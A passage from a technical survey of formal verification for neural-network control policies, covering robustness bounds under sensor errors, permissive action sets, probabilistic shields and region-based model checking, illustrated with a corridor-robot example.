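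*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent receives observations from an unreliable sensor instead of the state itself. The paper assumes that the sensor's error rates may differ from the expected ones by up to δ, and distinguishes two cases. In the "sticky" case, the error rates are unknown but stay the same throughout the run. In the "non-sticky" case, they may depend on what has happened so far. Individual readings can vary in both cases.

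Their example is a rover that can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer way round. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in any other kind. The rover measures the size of the grains and then their texture, and both measurements can be wrong. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should go round. If it correctly measures "large" but then wrongly measures "smooth", it drives into the sand and gets stuck. If it wrongly measures both "small" and "smooth", it goes round, as it should.

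Some invented numbers show what this does to the bounds. Let the size measurement be right with probability 0.8, and let the probability of a false "smooth" be somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. If this probability is some fixed p, the rover avoids the sand with probability

0.8 · (1 − p) + 0.2 · p = 0.8 − 0.6p,

which is 0.62 in the worst case, at p = 0.3. If the error rate may depend on the earlier measurement, the worst case combines p = 0.3 after "large" with p = 0.1 after "small". This gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

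Kraske and colleagues prove that the non-sticky worst case is never better than the sticky one. Their method computes the non-sticky worst case in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method exists for the sticky one unless P = NP, and the time to compute it may grow exponentially with the number of unknown error rates. A user may accept the pessimistic non-sticky bound because the tighter sticky bound takes too long to compute.

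### Restoring what the sets leave out

If the unknown reading is a feature with several levels, the simplest remedy for wide bounds is to use finer groups. Splitting the fuel group {8, 9, 10} into {8} and {9, 10} can only remove actions from the sets, so by monotonicity the interval cannot widen. But the finer groups are valid only if the real gauge can distinguish 8 from 9. In the key example, splitting the group would require knowing the reading itself.

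If the reading is fixed but unknown, the user can add it to the model. A state then has the form (s, r), where r is the reading, and the first step of every run is a free choice of r. After that, r never changes, and the network's action π(s, r) is the only one allowed. The induced MDP has a single choice left, at the very start:

worst case = min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9 and best case = max(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9.

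Building one Markov chain per reading and taking the lowest and highest of their exact values gives the same result. A taxi gauge with a constant but unknown error of −1, 0 or +1 needs three chains. If the error can also change whenever the taxi refuels, the model needs a new choice of r only at each refuelling.

The price is size. With m possible readings, the model can have up to m times as many states, and several unknown readings multiply.

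If the user knows how likely each reading is, weighting the actions by these probabilities turns the induced MDP into a Markov chain with one exact value, as Gross and Spieker do for networks that pick their actions at random. The weights must also account for any connection between choices. Suppose both readings in the key example are equally likely. If the sensor draws a new reading before each choice, the user can weight the two actions in each state by one half. The key then matches the door with probability 0.5, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.45. If the sensor draws one reading per run, the user has to weight the two whole behaviours instead, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

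Often the user knows only a limit on how often a reading is wrong. Suppose the blurred camera makes the network pick b instead of a with probability at most q in each stage, whatever happened before. In the worst case, the robot passes each stage with probability (1 − q) · 0.95 + q · 0.8 = 0.95 − 0.15q, so it reaches the goal with probability (0.95 − 0.15q)². For q = 0.2 this is 0.846, compared with 0.64 when b is allowed without a limit.

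Kraske and colleagues use limits of this kind for the non-sticky case. In each step of their model, the environment first moves to a new state, and then the sensor produces a reading whose probability lies in a given interval. If the model combined these two parts into one transition, the solver could choose numbers that no real sensor could produce, because the probabilities of the readings might not add up to 1.

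Because a larger error limit never improves the worst case, the user can also find how unreliable the sensor can become before the worst case is unacceptable, by repeatedly halving an interval of possible limits. Suppose the corridor robot must succeed with probability at least 0.8. With q = 0.5, the worst case is 0.766, which is too low. With q = 0.25 it is 0.833, which is enough, and with q = 0.375 it is 0.799, just too low. The search converges to q ≈ 0.370. Kraske and colleagues apply this search to δ and return the last value that passed, so if the worst-case values are exact, the result does not exceed the true limit. Their implementation, which approximates these values, handles models with tens of thousands of states.

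### Taxis with a coarse fuel gauge

In their COOL-MC paper, Gross and colleagues tested the effect of wider groups. They trained one network for 37,000 episodes and a second for 60,000 to control a taxi with a ten-unit fuel tank and two jobs to complete. With exact fuel readings, the second network always completes both jobs and never runs out of fuel.

They then treated all fuel levels from a chosen starting level up to 10 as indistinguishable. A starting level of 8, for example, groups levels 8, 9 and 10. As the starting level rose, the group shrank and the minimal and maximal probabilities moved closer together.

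Monotonicity predicts this. In every state, any action allowed at a starting level of 9 is also allowed at a starting level of 8, so the interval for 8 must contain the interval for 9. At a starting level of 10, every group has one member, and the interval shrinks to the network's exact value. The second network's exact values for finishing both jobs and for running out of fuel are perfect, so any gap for these two properties would lie entirely on the unfavourable side.

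How much the interval widens depends on how often the network's choice changes within a group. If the taxi drives the same way at fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, grouping them does not widen the interval. Grouping upper levels probably has a milder effect than grouping lower ones, since a taxi with a nearly full tank seldom needs to refuel. Extending a group down to level 2 or 3 would hide the information that the network needs to decide when to refuel.

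These bounds can also widen when the analysis treats linked choices as independent. A real gauge with a coarse scale might always show the lowest level in a group, but the worst-case policy may treat a full tank as level 8 at one crossroads and level 10 at the next, depending on which does more harm.

The study of attacks on trained networks by Gross and colleagues shows that small errors can be enough to produce the worst possible result. They calculated nine worst cases across four tasks, each with one feature off by one or two. In four of the nine, all in the taxi task, the probability of the bad outcome rose from 0 to 1, so a wider range of errors could not make these results worse.

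The paper also tried an attack of its own, which picks the feature whose disturbance has the greatest effect on the property. In three of those four taxi cases, it did as much damage as the worst case allowed. In five of the nine cases it fell well short, including these three:

| Outcome | Disturbed feature | Without attack | Their attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel, off by up to 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
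| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "done", off by 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | selling price, off by 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

An attacker who can choose a new false reading in every state can achieve these high worst cases, because each set contains only actions that some permitted reading causes. A worst-case policy can therefore be translated, state by state, into an attack that achieves exactly the computed probability, and the paper describes how to extract it. An opponent who controls the fuel reading can thus reach the value of 1.00, but this value may be far too pessimistic for a worn gauge with a constant error, since the sets can allow combinations of actions that no single error would cause.

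### Guaranteed rewards under growing disturbance

Researchers who certify total reward instead of the probability of an event see the same pattern. Wu and colleagues describe how a larger disturbance ε lets the network's action change at more moments in the run and makes more actions possible at each of these moments.

The corridor can illustrate both. In the earlier example of averaged scores, the network in stage 2 could be made to pick b from a disturbance of 0.040 upwards, and c from 0.082. Let the corresponding limits in stage 1 be 0.060 and 0.100. The guarantee then falls in steps:

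| Disturbance ε | Set in stage 1 | Set in stage 2 | Guaranteed probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.040 | {a} | {a} | 0.9025 |
| 0.040 to 0.060 | {a} | {a, b} | 0.76 |
| 0.060 to 0.082 | {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 |
| 0.082 to 0.100 | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | 0.40 |
| 0.100 and above | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.25 |

Wu and colleagues' search finds such steps for total reward in deterministic environments. It starts with no disturbance and keeps a list of the values of ε at which another action becomes possible. It then moves to the smallest value on the list, follows all the new runs, and records the lowest reward among them. The possible runs don't change between consecutive values on the list, so the search can skip the values in between.

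Wu and colleagues applied their methods to networks trained in nine ways. In the video game Freeway, the most robust networks' guaranteed rewards equaled their rewards under an actual attack over a wide range of disturbances, so those guarantees could not be improved. In Pong, the search gave guarantees above zero only for small disturbances. Some networks that did equally well under attack had very different guarantees.

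Another of their bounds shows the effect of longer runs. It concerns a policy that adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. If a run has H steps and each observation can be off by up to ε, the p-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ).

For the median (p = 0.5), with ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a run of 100 steps gives p′ = 0.16, so the guaranteed median under attack is the reward that the undisturbed policy exceeds in 84 percent of runs. With the same disturbance per step, a run of 400 steps gives p′ = 0.023, and the guaranteed median falls to the reward that the undisturbed policy exceeds in 97.7 percent of runs.

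*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to tolerate larger disturbances, and gives a formula for the size up to which the expected reward stays above a chosen level ξ. If the reward is never negative and is at least r₁ with probability P or more, the total disturbance over the run may be as large as

σ · (Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ / r₁)).

For example, suppose a policy earns at least 100 points with probability 0.95, and σ is 0.1. The policy can tolerate a disturbance of 0.036 if its expected reward must stay above 90 points, 0.080 if it must stay above 80, and 0.164 if 50 points are enough. This formula serves a similar purpose to the search for the largest tolerable sensor error.

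*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reports how the guarantee changes as the disturbance grows in two standard control tasks (landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole) and a maintenance problem. In all of the landing results, the guaranteed level stayed the same or fell with each increase in the disturbance, and pole balancing showed similar trends. These guarantees come from sampled runs and hold with 99 percent confidence, so they are not sound in the way the model checker's bounds are. The disturbance is also a budget for the whole run, whereas Wu and colleagues allow up to ε at every step, so the same number represents a much weaker attacker here.

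The method replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to handle. This set contains every way of redistributing the probabilities of runs that changes them by no more than a certain amount. For one of the two ways in which the paper measures disturbances, the amount is

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1.

In the landing task, where σ is 0.05, the calculation can shift 38 percent of the probability from good runs to bad ones with a budget of 0.05, 68 percent with a budget of 0.1, and 95 percent with a budget of 0.2. With larger budgets, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the worst runs, much as a bound over the full range of actions ignores what the network has learned.

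The maintenance problem suggests why moderately cautious training helped. A machine wears out over ten levels. Servicing it costs 2 units, and waiting until it reaches the last level costs 5. The best policy services the machine once the wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. The paper's explanation is that a policy with a lower threshold is more likely to make the same decision when the reading is slightly off. A lower threshold may also reduce the loss from a single wrong decision. A false reading near a low threshold delays the service of a machine that is still in good condition, while the same error near a high threshold may let the machine fail. If the threshold is too low, needless servicing costs more than this saves, and the guaranteed level falls again.

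## Choosing action sets that keep the worst case acceptable

A user can also start from a fixed requirement and look for the largest action sets whose worst case still meets it. Every network whose actions all stay within these sets then meets the requirement, including networks not yet trained.

Suppose the corridor robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.7. If it always picks a, it succeeds with probability 0.9025, so there is room for other actions. Action c is out of the question, because a single use of it lowers the worst case to 0.475 or less. Action b fits into either stage, but not into both:

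| Set in stage 1 | Set in stage 2 | Worst case | At least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a} | 0.9025 | yes |
| {a, b} | {a} | 0.76 | yes |
| {a} | {a, b} | 0.76 | yes |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 | no |

The two solutions with a worst case of 0.76 are both maximal, since adding any action to either breaks the requirement. Neither contains the other, so there is no single most permissive solution.

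*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difficulty with an example whose numbers happen to match the corridor's. Two states offer two actions each, and only one of the four resulting policies is unsafe, with a risk of 0.36 against a limit of 0.3. If each state allows every action that the three safe policies take there, the unsafe policy is allowed too. Junges and colleagues call a combination of actions that breaks the requirement a conflict set, and prove that the number of minimal conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, a corridor of ten stages with a requirement of 0.3 can allow b in any four stages but not in five, which gives at least 210 maximal solutions.

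### Measuring what the sets forbid

To choose among maximal solutions, the user has to say which actions matter most. In the method of Dräger and colleagues, the user gives each action in each state a penalty ψ(s, a), which is added to the total whenever the sets forbid that action. The task is to find the sets with the lowest total penalty among those that are sound, meaning that every compliant policy meets the requirement. The models can also include an opponent, such as a second robot that gets in the way, and soundness then has to hold whatever the opponent does.

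A static penalty is the sum over all states:

static penalty = Σ ψ(s, a), over all states s and all actions a not in τ(s)

If every penalty in the corridor is 1, both maximal solutions have a total penalty of 3, because each forbids three of the six actions. If the camera blurs only in stage 2, the user may care more about tolerating b there and can raise the penalty for forbidding it to 3. The solution that allows b in stage 2 then still has a total penalty of 3, while the one that allows b in stage 1 has a total of 5.

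A dynamic penalty is the highest expected sum of penalties that any compliant policy can collect during a run, so it weights each state by how often the robot visits it. If each forbidden action has a penalty of 1, allowing b in stage 1 gives a dynamic penalty of 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9, since the robot reaches stage 2, where two actions are forbidden, with probability at most 0.95. Allowing b in stage 2 instead gives 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95. By this measure, it is slightly better to allow b in stage 1, which every run visits.

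Low penalties can be misleading, because solvers searching for highly permissive sets often return sets that leave few states reachable, as Junges and colleagues noticed. Forbidding one action may cut off a large part of the model, and the solver can then allow every action in that part without penalty, even though the robot never gets there. Dynamic penalties have the same weakness, because a state that the robot never visits adds nothing to them. Junges and colleagues suggest measuring permissiveness only over reachable states, but their attempts to guide the solver toward this slowed it down drastically.

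### Finding the least restrictive sets

Finding the best sets is much harder than computing the worst case for given sets. Dräger and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether sound sets exist with a penalty no greater than a given number. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of packing items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a state with a choice, its weight becomes a penalty, and its value becomes a reward. The decision problem is also in NP, since a model checker can quickly verify a proposed solution.

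In practice, they hand the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which optimise a linear function under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the sets allow action a in state s, and 0 if they forbid it. A second variable, x(s), is a real number between 0 and 1 that stands for the worst case from s. For the corridor, the program is:

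minimise Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)) − x(stage 1), subject to

x(stage 1) ≥ 0.7

Σ y(s, a) ≥ 1 in each stage s, with the sum over all actions a

x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) + (1 − y(s, a)) for each stage s and action a

with x(goal) = 1 and x(crash) = 0. The first constraint is the requirement, and the second ensures that at least one action remains in each stage. The third limits the worst case to what each allowed action gives. If an action is forbidden, the term 1 − y(s, a) equals 1, and the constraint no longer has any effect because no probability exceeds 1. If the solver tries to allow b in both stages, the third constraint gives x(stage 2) ≤ 0.8 and x(stage 1) ≤ 0.64, which contradicts the requirement. The term −x(stage 1) in the first line breaks ties in favour of the better worst case. In the corridor it leaves the tie unbroken, since both maximal solutions reach 0.76.

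Loops could let the solver allow "wait" in stage 2 and incorrectly return a high worst case. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by adding variables that rank the states, much like the ranks in a certificate.

The solvers produce a series of sound solutions with progressively lower penalties, so a user can stop early and still have a guarantee. Two additions to the program often helped. One limits each x(s) to the full range of values from that state, which an ordinary model checker can compute beforehand. The other allows at most one zero-penalty action in each state.

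Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of task. In one, an investor must achieve 90 percent of the highest expected profit, and the solution showed that after buying shares immediately the investor can act freely. In another, a phone app that shows stock prices always had to keep a choice of at least two data sources, in case one failed. The table compares the time for computing a single policy that meets the requirement with the time for computing optimal action sets, using the solver Gurobi and both additions:

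| Task | States | One policy (s) | Action sets (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching agreement in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Investing in shares | 21,593 | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Managing local energy demand | 62,245 | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

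Solving time depends less on the number of states than on the number of actions in the states where the controller chooses, because each of those actions adds an integer variable. It also depends on the solver. A second solver, CPLEX, took 184.5 seconds for the team task and found no optimal solution for the investor within the five-minute limit. Because of rounding, it also sometimes reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. A user should therefore recompute the worst case of the finished sets with a model checker, which takes little time compared with the search.

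### Forbidding an action some of the time

The corridor's two solutions have a worst case of 0.76, more than the required 0.7, but neither has room for another action. A randomised multi-strategy can use up this slack by drawing the action set itself at random. Suppose stage 1 allows {a, b}. Whenever the robot enters stage 2, the program tosses a fair coin and allows {a} on heads and {a, b} on tails. The worst case is

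0.8 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7,

which just meets the requirement. Because the program forbids b in stage 2 only half the time, the static penalty falls from 3 to 2.5.

Dräger and colleagues prove that randomised sets can achieve penalties that fixed sets cannot. With static penalties, however, a best randomised solution may not exist. For example, if stage 2 offers the actions "a" and "wait", the program can forbid waiting with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot must then eventually move on, and its worst case from stage 2 is 0.95. Lowering the probability to 0.001 gives the same worst case with a lower penalty, and every smaller positive probability reduces the penalty further, but with a probability of 0 the robot may wait forever.

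Randomised sets are also harder to compute. The program would have to multiply two unknowns, the probability of allowing a set and the resulting value, so it would no longer be linear. Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/M and add states to the model to represent the random draw. They show that two sets per state are enough. With M = 100, the smaller of their cloud models still grows from 8,841 to 29,447 states.

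Within five minutes, the solver found sound randomised sets for all six models in this test. For one version of the phone app, the penalty fell from 19.13 with fixed sets to 12.27 with M = 100 and 9.12 with M = 200. It rose to 17.18 with M = 300, presumably because the solver ran out of time on the larger program, since a finer grid should allow better solutions. Randomisation did not improve the result for the investor.

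### Learning inside safe sets

Action sets are useful before training as well as after it. In the experiments of Junges and colleagues, a robot knows the layout of a building and how a janitor moves around in it, but not how much fuel each floor surface costs. It has to try the surfaces to find out, and it must not run into the janitor too often while it learns. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Find action sets under which every compliant policy is safe.
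2. Let the robot learn the cheapest policy within these sets by trial and error.
3. Compute a lower bound on the cost of any policy, using what the robot has learned and ignoring safety.
4. Stop if the learned policy is cheap enough or matches the lower bound. Otherwise, exclude the policies tried so far and go back to step 1.

For the first step they use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions resemble the constraints of Dräger and colleagues, but the solver does not minimise a penalty. It finds some safe sets, and the program then adds actions until no more fit, which gives one of the maximal solutions.

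In a model with 625 states and a collision limit of 0.1, the first sets took 813 seconds to compute and already contained the safe policy with the lowest fuel cost, 88.6. The lower bound remained at 84, so the bounds could not confirm that this policy was optimal. A second task, in which an explorer must stay in radio contact, needed more rounds. In its larger version, with 1,495 states, the first sets took 15 seconds, but the best policy in them had a cost of 163.1. After seven rounds and 1,319 seconds, the cost had fallen to 78.2, while the optimum was 72.9. These models are small, and the method assumes that the user knows all the transition probabilities and is missing only the costs.

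### Shields and local rules

A faster approach evaluates each action separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) places a shield between the agent and its environment to block actions that are too risky compared with the best one available. The method runs the model checker only once, to compute the value of every action assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It stores these values in a lookup table, and the user can change the threshold δ for blocking actions at any time.

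For reaching a goal, the rule is to allow an action if

value of the action ≥ δ × value of the best action.

In the corridor, the ratio for b is 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.842 in stage 2 and 0.76 / 0.9025 = 0.842 in stage 1. With δ = 0.8, the shield allows b in both stages, and the worst case is 0.64. This is 0.709 of the optimum, even though each action alone reduces the value by at most a fifth.

If a run has at most n decisions, the rule guarantees δⁿ of the optimum. Guaranteeing 0.7 in the corridor with this bound requires δ ≥ √(0.7 / 0.9025) ≈ 0.881, which makes the shield block b everywhere. No value of δ yields either of the two maximal solutions, because b has the same ratio in both stages.

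Jansen and colleagues instead state their rule in terms of the risk of something bad. An action passes if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk available. The ratio of the lowest risk to the risk of b is 0.0975 / 0.24 ≈ 0.41 in stage 1 and 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 in stage 2, so δ = 0.3 allows b only in stage 1, which happens to be a maximal solution. With δ = 0.2, the shield allows b in both stages again. A user can find a suitable δ by trial, but has to compute the worst case of the resulting action sets for each value tried.

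An absolute threshold does not solve the problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with at least a given probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within a margin κ of the safest. A corresponding rule for the corridor would allow every action after which the robot can still reach the goal with probability at least 0.7. Action b passes in stage 1 with 0.76 and in stage 2 with 0.8, so the worst case is again 0.64. The rule applies the same threshold in every state, regardless of how much risk the robot has already taken. The paper acknowledges that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. The paper mainly addresses the case where the transition probabilities may be unknown. Its method learns intervals for them from experience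 and uses PRISM to compute each action's value under the least favourable probabilities in these intervals.

To keep the whole run above a limit, the user can work backwards from the last stage and judge each action by its worst case under the action sets already chosen for later states. Suppose the worst case from each stage must be at least 80 percent of the optimum from that stage. In stage 2 the limit is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so action b, which gives 0.8, is allowed, and the worst case from stage 2 is 0.8. In stage 1 the limit is 0.8 × 0.9025 = 0.722. Action a gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and passes, but b gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and fails. The best action always passes, so no set is empty.

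| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at least 0.8 of the best | {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 |
| Value at least 0.9 of the best | {a} | {a} | 0.9025 |
| Value at least 0.7 | {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 |
| Jansen and colleagues' risk rule, δ = 0.3 | {a, b} | {a} | 0.76 |
| Jansen and colleagues' risk rule, δ = 0.2 | {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.64 |
| Backwards, at least 80 percent of the optimum | {a} | {a, b} | 0.76 |

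The backward method is fast, but it gives priority to keeping actions available late in the run, even if the user would prefer more choice earlier. It also needs a model without loops, because a loop has no last state to start from and its action sets and worst-case values depend on each other.

Lists of options for doctors and other human users need the same kind of guarantee. Milani Fard and Pineau give two algorithms for computing near-optimal sets in discrete models. Tang and colleagues learn action values from experience without a model, using temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after each step. They prove optimality guarantees for their algorithm, but when the values are learned from a limited number of patient records, errors in those values carry over to the sets.

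### Keeping account of risk

A rule that depends on past actions can allow more policies than any fixed action sets. In the corridor, such a rule could allow b in stage 2 only if the robot took a in stage 1. This admits all three safe deterministic policies and excludes only "b, then b".

A risk budget is one way to implement such a rule. The robot starts with a budget of 0.3, the highest acceptable probability of a crash. If it takes b in stage 1, it crashes with probability 0.2, so its budget x for stage 2 must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8x ≤ 0.3, which makes x at most 0.125. In stage 2 the robot can then take a, which has a risk of 0.05, but not b, which has a risk of 0.2. If the robot takes a first, the budget for stage 2 is 0.25 / 0.95 ≈ 0.263, which is enough for b.

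With a budget of 0.125, the robot could also choose a and b with equal probability, since 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.125. *ProSh* (2025) applies this kind of mixing to networks that choose actions at random. Its shield adjusts the network's action probabilities to fit the remaining budget before the program draws an action. ProSh learns the risks instead of computing them from a model, so its protection depends on how accurate these estimates are. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a known model and an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. It proves that every memoryless policy in the shielded model meets the limit, and that the best of them earns nearly as much reward as any safe policy can.

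Even a shield that tracks the agent's full history cannot both allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. The first step leads to one of two equally likely states, each with a harmless action and one that leads to disaster. If the probability of disaster may be at most 0.5, a policy that takes the dangerous action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent chooses the dangerous action in one state, its history doesn't show what it would have done in the other. A risk budget has the same limitation because it must be divided between the two states before the first step.

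Heck and colleagues therefore look for "saturated" shields, which would become unsafe if any further policy were added. The two maximal solutions for the corridor are a simple case of the same idea. They also construct shields that approach saturation step by step, either from logged behaviour or while the agent is running. In their experiments, these shields were significantly more permissive than alternatives with the same guarantee. A simpler shield, based on worst-case assumptions about unobserved branches, was no more permissive than one that allows no avoidable risk. However, the more permissive shields may need a very large log.

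### Using the sets with a trained network

The simplest use of the finished sets is to test a network by querying it in every state it can reach and checking whether its action lies in that state's set. If it always does, the network meets the requirement, and no more probabilities need to be calculated. If a sensor fault leaves several actions possible in a state, all of them must lie in the set.

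For one fixed network, the model checker can compute the exact value directly, so the test offers little advantage. The test becomes useful when a developer retrains the network every week or compares many candidates, because the same action sets can be reused for every network.

A network can fail the test and still be safe. If the user allows b only in stage 1, a network that picks a and then b fails, although it reaches the goal with probability 0.76. The user can then compute the network's own value or look for other action sets that include its actions. Raising the penalties for forbidding those actions makes the solver favour such sets.

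The other use is to enforce the sets while the system runs. Heck and colleagues distinguish two designs. A pre-shield gives the network the allowed actions in advance, so it can pick, for example, the one with the highest score. A post-shield lets the network choose freely and replaces any choice that is not allowed. Suppose a network always picks b and so reaches the goal with probability 0.64. If the sets allow b only in stage 1, either design changes its second action to a, and the probability rises to 0.76. The guarantee holds for any replacement rule that picks an action from the set.

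Enforcing the action sets also narrows the wide bounds of softmax networks. The deployed program can set the probability of each action outside the set to zero and scale up the rest so that they sum to one. If a network picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the set is {a, b}, the new probabilities are 0.9375 for a and 0.0625 for b. The network then performs no worse than the worst case over the action sets, however it was trained.

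All this assumes that the shield has access to the exact state. If it reads the same coarse fuel gauge as the taxi network, and a reading could mean level 8, 9 or 10, it can safely allow only the actions that are in all three levels' sets. For example, if the taxi must turn east to refuel at level 8 but may go north or east at levels 9 and 10, the shield must allow only east at all three levels. If the three sets have no action in common, the user needs different sets or a finer gauge.

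*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields that rule out every violation to cases where observations arrive late. It also tests such shields, along with probabilistic ones, in driving simulators, where they are meant to keep cars from hitting other road users.

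## Computing bounds when states are grouped into regions

So far, the model has represented every state separately. This is impossible if a feature is continuous, such as the angle of a pole, and impractical if whole-number features have a huge number of combinations. The usual remedy is to group many states into one region, such as all states in which the pole leans between 0 and 2 degrees, and to build an MDP whose states are the regions. Unlike with the groups of fuel levels for the taxi network, the model then doesn't record the exact state, so the calculation has to allow for every state in the region and every action the network takes in any of them.

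### Four cells in the corridor

Suppose stage 2 of the corridor is divided across its width into four 1-metre cells. The network picks action a in cells 1, 2 and 3, and action b in cell 4. In stage 1 it always picks a, and the robot always enters stage 2 somewhere in cell 3. The robot therefore reaches the goal with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

If all four cells form one region, the region's action set is {a, b}, and the worst case falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Splitting the region can remove b, but only if the cut is in the right place:

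| Regions in stage 2 | Action set where the robot enters | Bounds on reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| cells 1 to 4 | {a, b} | 0.76 to 0.9025 |
| cells 1 and 2; cells 3 and 4 | {a, b} | 0.76 to 0.9025 |
| cells 1 to 3; cell 4 | {a} | 0.9025 to 0.9025 |

Cutting the region through the middle doesn't tighten the bounds here, because cells 3 and 4 still share a region. Cutting it at the decision boundary, where the network's choice changes, gives the exact value. The network's choice between a and b was already fixed in each state, so the gap came only from the coarse regions. More computation can narrow this kind of gap.

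The unknown position also makes the robot's next cell uncertain. If the robot starts somewhere in cell 3 and an action moves it half a metre to the right, it ends up between 2.5 and 3.5 metres from the left wall. The model must therefore include cell 4 and its action b as a possibility, even if the robot was really at 2.2 metres and stayed in cell 3.

The highest failure probability in the region model is still a valid upper bound. For every state s in a region R,

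Pr_s(F≤k fail) ≤ max Pr_R(F≤k fail),

where the maximum is over all choices that the region model leaves open. One way of making these choices is to pick, at every step, the part of the region that contains the true state. This reproduces the real run, so the maximum cannot be lower than the real probability. The argument requires that the next region contains every state the system could move to, and that a region counts as failed if even one of its states is a failure.

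The last rule means the minimum of the same model is not a valid lower bound. If failure begins 4 metres from the wall, a region from 3.9 to 4.1 metres counts as failed even though a robot at 3.95 metres is safe.

### Boxes and upper bounds on failure

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to networks that always pick the same action in a given state. Its program, MOSAIC, uses boxes as regions, so each feature has a lower and an upper limit. The environment follows known deterministic equations, and the randomness comes from faults in carrying out the actions. In the experiments, actions are "sticky", meaning that each one happens twice instead of once with probability 0.2.

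MOSAIC builds the MDP as follows:

1. Cover the possible initial states with boxes.
2. Divide each box into smaller boxes in which the network always picks the same action.
3. For each smaller box and each possible fault, compute a box that contains every state the system could move to, and add the transition with the probability of that fault.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes, up to the step limit. Do not continue from boxes that contain a failure state.
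5. Have PRISM compute the maximal probability of failure from each initial box.

The second step uses branch and bound to find where the network picks action a. The program adds a layer whose output is negative if the network picks a and positive otherwise, then computes an upper and a lower limit on this output over the whole box. The network always picks a in the box if both limits are negative, and never does if both are positive. If the limits have different signs, the program halves the box along its longest side and repeats the computation on each half.

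In the corridor, the first cut would be at 2 metres and the second at 3 metres, which happens to be the decision boundary. Usually the boundary lies between cuts, and the program stops cutting at a chosen precision. Any box still undecided at that point keeps both actions.

Smaller boxes also make the estimates more accurate. The networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If a unit's input has the same sign everywhere in the box, the program can describe the unit exactly. Otherwise it has to use an approximation.

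Each choice in the MDP pairs an action with the smaller box where the network takes it. For example, if the network picks b only in cell 4, the program computes where b leads from cell 4 alone. Pairing b with the whole region would also be valid, but it would add transitions that cannot occur in any real run.

If the failure probability of an initial box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and rebuilds the part of the MDP that starts there. This can reveal safe areas inside a box that looked unsafe as a whole.

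Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control tasks. In the pendulum task, the network pushes a pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cartpole task, the network moves a cart to balance a pole on top, so the state also includes the cart's position and speed. Both networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

The program computed bounds for up to seven steps. For the pendulum, the MDP had up to about 160,000 states, and 50 rounds of refinement increased this to about 225,000. Part of the initial area had an upper bound of 0, so failure within seven steps is impossible from there, and refinement revealed more such areas. The cartpole MDP had up to about 75,000 states, and large parts of the initial area had a bound close to 0. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cartpole.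 Training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a seven-step guarantee covers only the beginning of a run.

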